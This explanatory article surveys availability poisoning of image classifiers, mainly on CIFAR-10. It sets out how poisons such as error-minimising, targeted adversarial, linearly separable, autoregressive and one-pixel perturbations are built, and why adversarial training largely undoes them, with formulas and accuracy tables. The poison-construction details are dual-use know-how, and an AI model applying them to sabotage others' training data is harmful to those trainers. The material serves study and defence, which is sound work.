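# Defences against availability poisoning: how adversarial training, purification and detection work, and when they fail

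## What is availability poisoning, and what must a defence achieve?

Availability poisoning alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model does badly on ordinary inputs. The changes are small, often too small for a person to see, and the labels stay correct, so a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and is still labelled "dog". A neural network trained on such photographs fits them almost perfectly but fails on unaltered ones. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. A standard network correctly classifies about 94% of unseen CIFAR-10 photographs after training on clean data, but usually less than 25% after training on poisoned copies. Random guessing would give 10%.

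Availability poisoning is meant to lower a model's accuracy on inputs in general, while two other attacks that tamper with training data have narrower effects. A backdoor attack leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs intact and makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify particular inputs, such as photographs of one person.

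Researchers have not settled on a name for availability poisoning. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, use the term "clean-label generalisation attacks", and Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, use "delusive attacks". Many papers follow Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, and call the altered data "unlearnable examples". The terms for the two parties are more confusing, because Huang and colleagues call the person who alters the data the defender, while Tao and colleagues call the same person the attacker. Neutral terms are "poisoner" for whoever alters the data and "trainer" for whoever trains on it. In these terms, a defence is anything that lets the trainer learn from the altered data.

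### Who would do this

The disagreement over words reflects two uses of one technique. Huang and colleagues are concerned with the owners of personal data, whose photographs companies have collected from the web without consent and used to train commercial face-recognition systems. An owner who altered a selfie before posting it could still use it as a profile picture, but a network would learn little from it. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, imagine a social media company that alters every photograph before displaying it, which would protect its users and also preserve its advantage over rivals who scrape the site. Earlier, in *Learning to Confuse*, Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019) considered an organisation that releases internal data for peer assessment or academic research but does not want the recipient to build a working model from it.

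Tao and colleagues are concerned with sabotage. Many firms train on data from unknown users and public websites, which anyone may have tampered with. They cite a survey of 28 organisations whose practitioners feared data poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. They also mention rumours that the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab had poisoned competitors' products, but they call the rumours false, and the company denied them. They offer no confirmed incident, so their case for the threat is based on its plausibility and on practitioners' fears.

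In *A Survey on Unlearnable Data*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) take the data owner's point of view and classify methods for recovering the data as attacks. They add that what counts as an attack depends on who is using the technique and why, since a company could also make data unlearnable to hinder competitors. According to the survey, work in 2021 and 2022 dealt almost entirely with images. Methods for text, audio, medical signals and three-dimensional point clouds followed from 2023, but images still dominate, so nearly everything known about defences concerns image classifiers.

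### The poisoner's problem and the trainer's

The poisoner can change the images only once, before training begins, and has no control over the training itself. In the setting of Fowl and colleagues, the poisoner also does not know the trainer's network, its initialisation or the training routine. The poisoner leaves the labels unchanged, which defeats the usual kind of data cleaning. Tao and colleagues point out that the poison would still work even if experts relabelled every image correctly.

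Researchers make different assumptions about how much of the data the poisoner controls. Huang and colleagues assume that an owner can change only their own portion, but most experiments alter the whole training set. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022) justify this in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* by supposing that the poisoner runs the server that hosts the data.

The poisoner's aim is an optimisation problem with two levels, one inside the other:

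$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\theta^*(\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

The second line describes the trainer. There are $n$ training examples, each an image $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, and the poisoner adds a change $\delta_i$ to each image. The network $f$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the network's output differs from the label and close to zero when it matches. The $\arg\min$ selects the parameters with the lowest total loss on the altered images, so $\theta^*(\delta)$ denotes the parameters of the trained network. The poisoner can influence these parameters only through $\delta$, the whole collection of changes.

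In the first line, the poisoner chooses changes from a permitted set $\Delta$ to maximise the trained network's average loss on unaltered images. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of these images with their labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that distribution.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network because, as Fowl and colleagues explain, each step to improve $\delta$ would require the poisoner to run the entire training procedure and then differentiate back through all of it. Practical poisons avoid that calculation in different ways.

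The trainer wants the opposite. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, a benchmark that puts many poisons and defences through the same tests, write the trainer's problem as

$$\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta),\,y)\big]\quad\text{with}\quad\theta=g(\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{poi}}$ is the poisoned training set, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}$ is a set of unaltered test images, and $g$ is the whole procedure that turns training data into a trained network. A defence is a choice of $g$. It may process the images before ordinary training or change the training itself.

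### How small is a small change?

The limit $\Delta$, called the perturbation budget, prevents the poisoner from replacing the photographs with static. A mathematical norm measures how much of the budget a change uses. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 values in total. Files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these to run from 0 to 1.

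The L-infinity norm of a change is the size of its largest single entry. A budget of 8/255 lets the poisoner alter all 3,072 numbers, each by at most 8 of the 255 steps. Huang and colleagues assume that people do not notice changes this small, and 8/255 has become the usual budget.

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it limits the total change but lets the poisoner choose how to distribute it. With an L2 budget of 1, the poisoner could move every number by about 4.6 steps, or move one number from 0 to 255 and leave the rest unchanged. Changing every number by the full 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74.

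The L0 norm counts how many places have changed, regardless of how much. An L0 budget of 1, counted in pixels, allows one pixel to change to any colour. Turning a black pixel white is a change of 1 in the L-infinity norm, roughly 32 times the usual budget, but its L2 norm is only 1.73, about the same as that of a faint pattern over the whole image.

### Making a poison with a surrogate model

Poisoners don't know the trainer's network, so many compute their changes on a stand-in, called the surrogate model. They usually do this with projected gradient descent. The poisoner calculates how the surrogate's loss responds to each number in the image, changes every number slightly in the direction that helps the attack, clips the total change back to the budget, and repeats.

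The best-known poison is the error-minimising one (EM) of Huang and colleagues. It solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f'(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

where $f'$ is the surrogate and $\epsilon$ the budget. Both levels push the loss down. The poisoner starts with an untrained surrogate and trains it on the images for a few steps. Then the poisoner holds the surrogate still and adjusts the change to each image so that the surrogate's loss towards the *true* label falls. The two stages alternate until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the altered images. The surrogate must get only limited training along the way, or effective noise does not emerge.

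EM assumes that a network learns by correcting its errors, so the network learns nothing from an example with no error left. On CIFAR-10, EM cut the clean test accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from 94.77% to 19.93%. The changes were computed on a ResNet-18, but they also reduced the accuracy of DenseNet-121, which has a different design, to 20.25%.

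Huang and colleagues also tried applying the same change to every image in a class, which lowered accuracy further, to 16.42%. However, this class-wise noise is easy to expose, because averaging the images of a class recovers it, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note. Later work has mostly used a separate change for each image. REM, a later method based on EM, computes its changes on an adversarially trained surrogate and aims to make them survive adversarial training.

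Tao and colleagues proposed a simpler method, the hypocritical perturbation (HYPO), which lowers the loss on the true label using a fixed surrogate model already trained on clean data. It is much weaker. In their test with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a network trained on the poisoned data still reached 61.35% accuracy.

Targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), from Fowl and colleagues, also uses a fixed surrogate trained on clean data, but pushes each image towards a *wrong* class. The poisoner picks a rule $g$ that sends every label to a different one, say dog to cat, and minimises

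$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,g(y_i)\big)$$

where $\theta^*$ are the surrogate's fixed parameters and $g$ now stands for the label rule. After 250 steps of projected gradient descent the surrogate takes the dog for a cat. The image keeps its label, "dog". Images of this sort are adversarial examples, which attackers normally use to fool a finished model, and here they serve as training data. ResNet-18 ended at 7.25% on CIFAR-10. A simpler version that only pushes images away from their true class did slightly better there, at 6.25%, but on ImageNet, with its thousand classes, the fixed wrong class made a large difference: accuracy fell to 1.45%, against 36.63% for the simpler version and 66.56% with clean data.

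This result contradicts an earlier one by Huang and colleagues, who tested error-*maximising* noise computed separately for each image and concluded that it could not stop a network from learning. They used 20 steps to compute the noise, while Fowl and colleagues used 250 and also allowed for random image transformations. These differences may explain the conflicting results. Tao and colleagues independently supported the stronger result, finding that adversarial changes towards a fixed wrong class reduced accuracy to 15.70%.

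Two other methods tackle the two-level problem more directly. Feng and colleagues' DeepConfuse (DC) trains a second network to generate the noise. It records how a stand-in classifier learns from the noisy images, then adjusts the generator so that this classifier does worse on clean ones. Tao and colleagues found that DC took a little over five days for CIFAR-10, while HYPO took less than 40 minutes. The neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA) replaces the unknown network with a mathematical approximation. Hapuarachchi and Xiong explain that an extremely wide network behaves during training like a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions follow from a measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. The poisoner can then maximise the loss of those predictions without assuming a particular network design.

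### Making a poison without one

Three further poisons need no surrogate, and their simplicity says a good deal about why poisoning works.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced linearly separable poisoning (LSP) in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They assign each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube and scatter random points around it, one per image. Each coordinate of a point becomes an 8 × 8 block of uniform value, so the result looks like a coarse mosaic. They scale the mosaic to an L2 norm of about 1.30 and add it to an image of the matching class. The mosaic does not depend on the image's content. The procedure takes under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour on a graphics processor for EM. Qin and colleagues do not consider the result stealthy, though Yu and colleagues do.

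Autoregressive poisoning (AR), the method of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, builds noise in which each value follows from its neighbours. The poisoner fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers and slides a 3 × 3 window across the image. At each position the ninth value is a weighted sum of the other eight:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}$$

Each class has its own set of weights $\beta$ for each colour channel. The poisoner then cuts off the random border and scales the noise to an L2 norm of 1. The patterns look complicated, and no two images receive the same one, but a small filter made of the eight weights and a −1 outputs exactly zero everywhere on noise from its own class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used such filters to set the parameters of a three-layer network by hand, and it classified the noise perfectly without any training. The same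 ten sets of processes also poisoned two other ten-class datasets.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes OPS, an attack that changes one pixel in each image. Every image in a class gets the same colour at the same position. For each class, the poisoner tries all 1,024 positions with eight extreme colours, 8,192 candidates in all, and keeps the one that differs most, and most consistently, from the original pixels at that position. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 15.56% test accuracy.

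The accuracies below come from Qin and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every training image poisoned and no defence beyond random cropping and flipping. The same network reached 94.32% accuracy when trained on clean data.

| Poison | Budget | Surrogate | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC | L-infinity, 8/255 | yes | 15.19% |
| NTGA | L-infinity, 8/255 | yes | 22.76% |
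| HYPO | L-infinity, 8/255 | yes | 70.38% |
| EM | L-infinity, 8/255 | yes | 20.78% |
| TAP | L-infinity, 8/255 | yes | 6.27% |
| LSP | L2, 1.30 | no | 13.06% |
| AR | L2, 1.00 | no | 11.74% |
| OPS | L0, 1 pixel | no | 14.69% |

### Why the changes work

Some poisoning methods lower the loss and others raise it, yet they do the same damage. Yu and colleagues looked for something the poisons had in common. They gave each perturbation the label of its image and trained a linear classifier, which can only add up weighted pixel values, on the perturbations alone. On clean CIFAR-10 images, such a classifier fits 49.9% of the training set. It fitted 100% of the perturbations from DC, NTGA, EM and class-targeted TAP, and 91.5% of those from the simpler adversarial version. The perturbations are therefore linearly separable by label, or nearly so.

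They concluded that the perturbations act as a shortcut, a simple pattern that predicts the training label and lets a network fit the data without learning the content of the images. Shortcuts also arise by accident. For example, a network that has seen cows only on grass may learn to recognise grass instead of cows. A poisoner adds the shortcut to the training images deliberately, and ordinary test images do not contain it.

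To test whether separability causes the damage or is only a shared property, Yu and colleagues made separable noise from scratch, called LSP. It reduced ResNet-18's test accuracy to 13.54%, compared with 19.93% for EM. When they left out the step that turns single values into blocks, the noise was still separable, but networks trained with random cropping and flipping kept a high test accuracy. A shortcut must therefore also remain effective after the changes a trainer routinely makes to the images.

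Other experiments show more directly that networks learn the noise. When Feng and colleagues gave a poisoned network only the noise, it predicted the right class in 73% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset. Wu and colleagues moved perturbations onto other images. The prediction matched the perturbation rather than the image 72.43% of the time for a network trained on OPS and 48.97% for one trained on EM, compared with about 10%, which is chance, for a network trained on clean data.

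Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, dispute the linear part of this account. They report that AR noise and adversarial poisons have poor linear separability, close to that of clean data. For the adversarial poisons, this conflicts with the measurements of Yu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues also observe that linear classifiers trained on poisoned images still reach more than 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images, while deep networks drop to about 10%. This second observation seems to be weaker evidence, since a linear classifier fits only half of the clean training images and so its accuracy has less room to fall.

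Their own explanation rests on mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Effective poisons lowered the mutual information between the features a network extracts from clean images and from poisoned ones, and larger reductions tended to go with larger losses of accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.78). But this is a correlation over about ten kinds of noise, and a network that had taken a shortcut would plausibly show the same pattern. AR is still evidence against the idea that the shortcut must be linear, because a network that scans an image with small filters can easily classify AR's noise, even if a linear classifier cannot. The shortcut is probably better described as easy for the trainer's network to pick up.

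TAP needs a further explanation, because it drives accuracy *below* chance. A network that relied on a pattern missing from the test images would be reduced to guessing, with about 10% accuracy. Fowl and colleagues traced the difference to the features in the perturbations. They found that a network trained on dog images perturbed towards "cat" classifies clean cats as dogs, because it has learned to associate real cat features with the label "dog".

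To confirm this, they kept the poisoned images but relabelled each one with the wrong class that the surrogate assigned to it. Accuracy on clean images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%, so the perturbations were useful training material with misleading labels. A trainer cannot use this relabelling as a defence, because it requires the surrogate, and building the surrogate requires the clean data. But the result distinguishes TAP from LSP and OPS, whose patterns are unrelated to the content of any class.

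### Measuring success

A defence succeeds to the extent that it restores clean test accuracy. Training accuracy is not a useful guide, because Fowl and colleagues' networks correctly classified 99.99% of the poisoned training images but only 6.16% of the same images in their original form. The benchmark is the accuracy of the same network trained on clean data, which was 94.32% in tests by Qin and colleagues. A defence that raises test accuracy under TAP from 6% to 85% recovers most of the loss but remains about nine points below that benchmark.

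Average accuracy can hide the damage when the poison covers only some classes. Yu and colleagues used LSP to poison one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on that class fell to 2.7%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.7%. They then altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face dataset. The network recognised those 50 in 13.6% of cases and everyone else in more than 80%. Accuracy on the altered classes is what matters to a data owner and to a trainer trying to undo the protection.

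When poisoning is spread across all classes but some images are clean, a defence should be compared with training on the clean images alone. Fowl and colleagues found that with a tenth of the images clean, a network trained on only that tenth reaches 82.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A defence that reaches 80% on the full mixture has therefore done worse than discarding the poisoned images. With no defence at all, adding the TAP images raised accuracy slightly, to 85.34%. Adding AR images can instead lower accuracy. In the experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, with 5% of the data clean, training on the clean images alone gave 74.97%, and adding the poisoned 95% reduced this to 62.69%, though results varied widely between runs. A defence that raised accuracy on the mixture back to 75% would have cancelled the harm but gained nothing from the poisoned images.

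## Why does adversarial training undo most of these poisons?

A poisoner has to keep the changes small, so the original image lies close to the altered one. Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label to each training image and to every image within a chosen distance of it. If that distance is at least as large as the poisoner's changes, those images include the original, even though the trainer has never seen it.

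Researchers developed adversarial training to protect finished models from adversarial examples. Huang et al. and Fowl et al. each tried it against their own poisons. Tao et al. proved a guarantee that covers any poison within a known budget, and tested the defence on six poisons.

### The algorithm

Most later work uses the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

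$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the network's loss on an image. The change can be no larger than the training radius $r$, which the trainer chooses. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss small on average. EM's formula is almost the same, except that its inner part searches for the change that most reduces the loss.

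Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent. Many poisoners run this procedure on a surrogate before training starts, whereas the trainer runs it on the network being trained. The search starts at a random point within the radius of the training image, and each step is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x}\mathcal{L}(f(x^{t};\theta),y)\big)\Big)$$

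where $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the direction of each change, and $\Pi$ clips any value that has strayed more than $r$ from the training image. After a set number of steps, the trainer updates the network to lower its loss on the resulting image, keeping the label unchanged. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Four such steps would take a pixel value from the centre of its range to the edge, which leaves some for changing course. The trainer repeats the search every time an image comes up, because the network has changed since the last time.

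Training on the worst image found may not reduce the worst-case loss, because the worst image changes whenever the network does. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, shows that it will if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. The worst-case loss fell steadily during training, and when they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, it kept ending at similar loss values. A much worse image could still exist, but gradient methods seem unlikely to find it.

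### A guarantee for any poison within the radius

The main theorem of Tao and colleagues compares two averages. One is the ordinary loss on clean data, which the trainer wants to reduce but cannot measure. The other is the adversarial loss on the poisoned data, which the trainer can work on directly. If every poisoned image $\hat{x}$ lies within $\epsilon$ of its original $x$ and keeps its label, then for any classifier $f$

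$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat{x},y)\sim\hat{\mathcal{D}}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f(\hat{x}+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

where $\hat{\mathcal{D}}$ is the distribution of poisoned data.

The proof starts with the set of all images within $\epsilon$ of one poisoned image. This set includes the original image, because distance is the same in both directions, so the maximum loss over the set is at least the loss on the original. Averaging over all images gives the theorem.

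The argument holds however the poisoner chose the changes, whether they lower a surrogate's loss, raise it, or were made without a surrogate. It also holds for any norm, provided that the trainer and the poisoner use the same one.

However, the bound is useful only if the right-hand side is small, and on CIFAR-10 it usually isn't. Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained a network on clean data with a radius of 8/255, and it classified only 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step projected gradient descent attack. If adversarial training on poisoned data did about as well, the theorem would guarantee a clean test accuracy of only about 46%, whereas Tao and colleagues measured around 85%. So the theorem justifies the approach but doesn't explain why the results are so good. It also concerns whole distributions, while a trainer has a finite sample, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge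 that the defence relies on the network generalising beyond that sample.

### A worked example

Tao and colleagues analysed a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model has two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each example has one strong feature, with mean $y$, and $d$ weak features, each with mean $\eta y$. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$.

With $\sigma=1$, $\eta=0.01$ and $d=10{,}000$, a single weak feature barely helps to predict the label, but all 10,000 together are as informative as the strong one. A poisoner who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon=2\eta=0.02$ can reverse the weak features but has almost no effect on the strong one. The weak features are therefore *non-robust*, meaning that they help to predict the label but a small change to the input can reverse them.

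A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. With weights $w$, its accuracy on clean data is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),\qquad \mu=(1,\,0.01,\,\dots,\,0.01)$$

where $\mu$ contains the clean means, $\|w\|$ is the L2 norm of the weights, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Ordinary training gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean in the training data.

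**Clean data.** The weights equal $\mu$. The numerator is $1+10{,}000\times0.01^2=2$ and the norm is $\sqrt{2}$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1.414)=92.1\%$.

The poisoner reverses the weak features by moving each mean from 0.01 to −0.01, and the classifier learns the weights $(1,-0.01,\dots,-0.01)$. On clean data the weak features now cancel the strong one, so the numerator is $1-1=0$ and accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

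The poisoner strengthens the weak features by moving each of their means to 0.03, so the classifier relies on them too heavily. The numerator is $1+10{,}000\times0.03\times0.01=4$ and the norm is $\sqrt{1+10{,}000\times0.03^2}=\sqrt{10}$, so the accuracy is $\Phi(1.265)=89.7\%$.

If the trainer now uses adversarial training with a radius of 0.02, the worst-case change moves each feature by 0.02 in the most harmful direction, whatever weight the classifier gives that feature.

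A reversed feature has mean −0.01, so ordinary training would give it a negative weight. In adversarial training, the worst-case change raises that mean to +0.01, and a negative weight causes errors. A positive weight is no better, because the worst-case change then lowers the mean to −0.03. The best weight is therefore zero, which leaves only the strong feature, and accuracy recovers to $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$.

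With a strengthened feature, the worst-case change reduces the mean from 0.03 to 0.01, which is exactly its clean value. The strong feature's mean falls slightly, to 0.98. The classifier learns the weights $(0.98,\,0.01,\dots,0.01)$, nearly the same as on clean data, and its accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.98+1}{\sqrt{0.98^2+1}}\right)=\Phi(1.414)=92.1\%$$

Adversarial training on clean data also ends with 84.1%. In the worst case, a weak feature's mean of 0.01 becomes −0.01, so training discards the weak features.

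| Training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| Weak features reversed | 50.0% | 84.1% |
| Weak features strengthened | 89.7% | 92.1% |

Adversarial training therefore makes the classifier ignore features that the poisoner has made misleading, and corrects the weight of features that the poisoner has exaggerated. A pattern absent from clean images would have a clean mean of zero and a poisoned mean of at most 0.02. The worst-case change can cancel that pattern completely, so the classifier would also give it no weight.

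The example also shows why random noise is a poor substitute. Noise of up to 0.02 in random directions leaves every mean unchanged and barely increases the spread. The classifier would learn almost the same weights, and reversing the weak features would still reduce accuracy to 50%.

Real networks are not linear, and photographs don't divide neatly into strong and weak features, but Tao and colleagues designed two of their poisons to resemble these cases. One pushes images towards a wrong class, which corresponds to reversing features. The other, HYPO, makes images easier for the surrogate to classify, which corresponds to strengthening features.

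### Results on CIFAR-10

Tao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with six poisons, using 8/255 as both the budget for each poison and the training radius. One poison is DC, and the other five are their own: adversarial changes towards a fixed wrong class, HYPO, versions of both that apply one change to a whole class, and a single patch of random noise for each class. For comparison, they also trained on images with added random noise of the same size. The last two columns show variants of adversarial training.

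| Training data | Ordinary | Random noise | Adversarial | GAIRAT | FAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% | 81.90% | 87.43% |
| DC | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% | 79.96% | 85.51% |
| Adversarial, per image | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% | 79.61% | 86.05% |
| HYPO, per image | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% | 82.68% | 88.98% |
| Adversarial, per class | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% | 82.05% | 84.39% |
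| HYPO, per class | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% | 82.81% | 84.22% |
| Random, per class | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% | 82.28% | 87.78% |

With ordinary training, the poisons reduced accuracy from 94.62% to between 9.40% and 61.35%. Adversarial training raised it to between 82.84% and 86.74%. Random noise added two points or less for five of the six poisons. It helped more against the sixth, the random patches, but accuracy reached only 27.56%.

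The fairest baseline for the adversarial column is its own result on clean data, 85.18%. For a trainer already using adversarial training, the worst of these poisons lowers accuracy by only another 2.3 points. HYPO's images gave a better result than clean ones, as the Gaussian example would predict for strengthened features. But the class-wise adversarial poison also beat clean data, which the example does not predict, and class-wise HYPO did worse. Tao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so differences of a point or two may mean nothing.

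The broader result held in their other tests. They computed poisons on one network and used them against four others, and adversarial training improved accuracy substantially wherever the poison had worked. It also helped on a two-class subset of ImageNet, and on a task where the network learns from unlabelled images by predicting how far each has been rotated. In a test on photographs of house numbers, adding clean images to the poisoned set improved the results further.

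More recently, Zhu and colleagues tested ten poisons on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. Eight left accuracy between 82.70% and 85.99%, compared with 85.10% for adversarial training on clean data. The other two lowered it to 75.72% and 70.56%.

### The price in accuracy

In tests by Tao and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by 9.4 points. A trainer who knows the data is poisoned will accept that reduction to get 85% accuracy instead of 15%, but the choice is harder for one who only suspects poisoning, because adversarial training lowers accuracy even if the data is clean. A poison that forces everyone to use adversarial training therefore still partly achieves the data owner's aim, since the resulting models are less accurate than they would be with ordinary training on clean data.

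Part of the loss comes from discarding useful information, as in the Gaussian example, where the weak features were worth eight points. Another part arises because an adversarially trained network has to separate whole regions around the training images rather than just the images themselves, which requires a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks sometimes failed at this and assigned every image to the same class.

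Larger networks have the same problem. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 could fit clean CIFAR-10 entirely, but they still made errors on the worst-case training images after 100 passes through the data. A slightly larger radius increased those errors considerably. At a radius of 16/255, ResNet-18 had trouble fitting even the unaltered training images.

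### Two variants

Friendly adversarial training (FAT) tries to lessen this drawback. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, observed that the usual search continues after it has fooled the network. It may alter a picture of a dog so much that the network's internal representation of it falls among those of cats. The network must then learn to call this image a dog while still recognising the cats with similar representations. FAT ends the search as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or a few steps later.

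The guarantee still holds for error rates when FAT stops its search early, even though the search may never get near the original image. If the network misclassifies the original, the region around the poisoned image contains at least one misclassified image, and FAT only has to find one.

In the table above, FAT did better than standard adversarial training on five of the six poisons, and by about 1.5 points on average across all six. Tao and colleagues suggest that FAT may benefit from a tighter bound on adversarial risk. A simpler explanation is that FAT sacrifices less accuracy even without poisons, since its accuracy on clean data was 2.3 points higher. FAT also tolerates a larger radius. On a wider network trained with clean CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reached 87.00% with a radius of 16/255, about the same as the 87.30% of standard adversarial training at 8/255. This could help a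 trainer who has to guess the poisoner's budget, although the experiment did not involve poisons.

GAIRAT, the method introduced in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, keeps the same search but weights each image by how many steps the search needs to fool the network. Images that need only a few steps lie near the boundary between classes. They get more weight than images that need many, so that the network uses its limited capacity where the boundary needs adjusting. This makes the finished model more resistant to attacks, but a trainer recovering poisoned data doesn't need that resistance. GAIRAT performed worse than standard adversarial training on clean data and on all six poisons.

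### The price in computing time

Each step of the search requires a full forward and backward pass through the network, and updating the parameters requires one more. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a search of $T$ steps therefore makes each batch of images take $T+1$ times as much computation as in ordinary training. Seven steps should take eight times as much, which is close to a measurement on CIFAR-10 in *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019), where adversarial training took 460 minutes and ordinary training of the same network took 56. The finished network runs as fast as one trained ordinarily.

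Some versions of adversarial training need less computation. FAT saves many of the backward passes, especially early in training, when the network is easy to fool. The method in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) updates the network at every step of the search, so every pass also trains the network, and the method needs nearly the same amount of computation as ordinary training. But that comparison assumes a long training run. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the free method takes more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can finish in minutes.

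A trainer could also replace the search with one large step. In the experiments of *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023), this recovered about as much accuracy from poisoned data as a ten-step search, which would reduce the computation to twice that of ordinary training. The paper's explanation is that the trainer only has to destroy a simple added pattern, which a weak search can do. But Mądry and colleagues found that single-step training with a large radius can teach the network to recognise the narrow range of changes that one step produces, and the network then does badly even on clean images. A trainer who uses a single step should therefore check the network's accuracy on images known to be clean.

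### Choosing the radius

The theorem requires a radius at least as large as the poisoner's budget, which the trainer usually doesn't know. In practice, a smaller radius is often enough and sometimes works better. Zhu and colleagues varied the radius while keeping the poisons at their usual strength. Fowl and colleagues devised the adversarial poison in this table.

| Training data | Ordinary | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
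|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| EM | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| NTGA | 23.11% | 87.87% | 88.36% | 86.27% | 84.22% |
| AR | 17.41% | 92.45% | 89.81% | 87.09% | 84.54% |

A radius of 2/255 does little against the adversarial poison but removes nearly all the effect of AR. Training on AR's images at that radius gave 92.45% accuracy, only two points below ordinary training on clean data. At 4/255, half the usual budget, all four poisons have lost most of their effect. Increasing the radius further mostly lowers accuracy.

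The Gaussian example suggests why a training radius of half the poisoning budget can be enough. The poisoner shifted each reversed feature by 0.02, but half of that shift cancelled the feature's original mean of 0.01, leaving a mean of −0.01 in the training data. A radius of 0.01 is therefore enough to make the feature worthless to the classifier. With a radius of 0.005, the classifier would still give the reversed features some weight, and accuracy would recover only to 67%. In the other case, once the radius reaches 0.03, the trainer discards the strengthened features along with the information they carry, and accuracy falls from 92.1% to 84.1%.

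Experiments with EM in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* show the same pattern over a wider range of radii. Training used no cropping or flipping, which probably lowered all the accuracies. The defence had no effect up to 2/255. Accuracy was still only 18.64% at 3/255, then rose to 69.92% at 4/255, peaked at 76.53% at 6/255, and fell to 61.70% at 16/255. Tao and colleagues found a similar pattern with poisons limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. The best radius was about 0.4 for the class-wise adversarial and HYPO poisons, 0.25 for their per-image versions, and only 0.1 for random patches.

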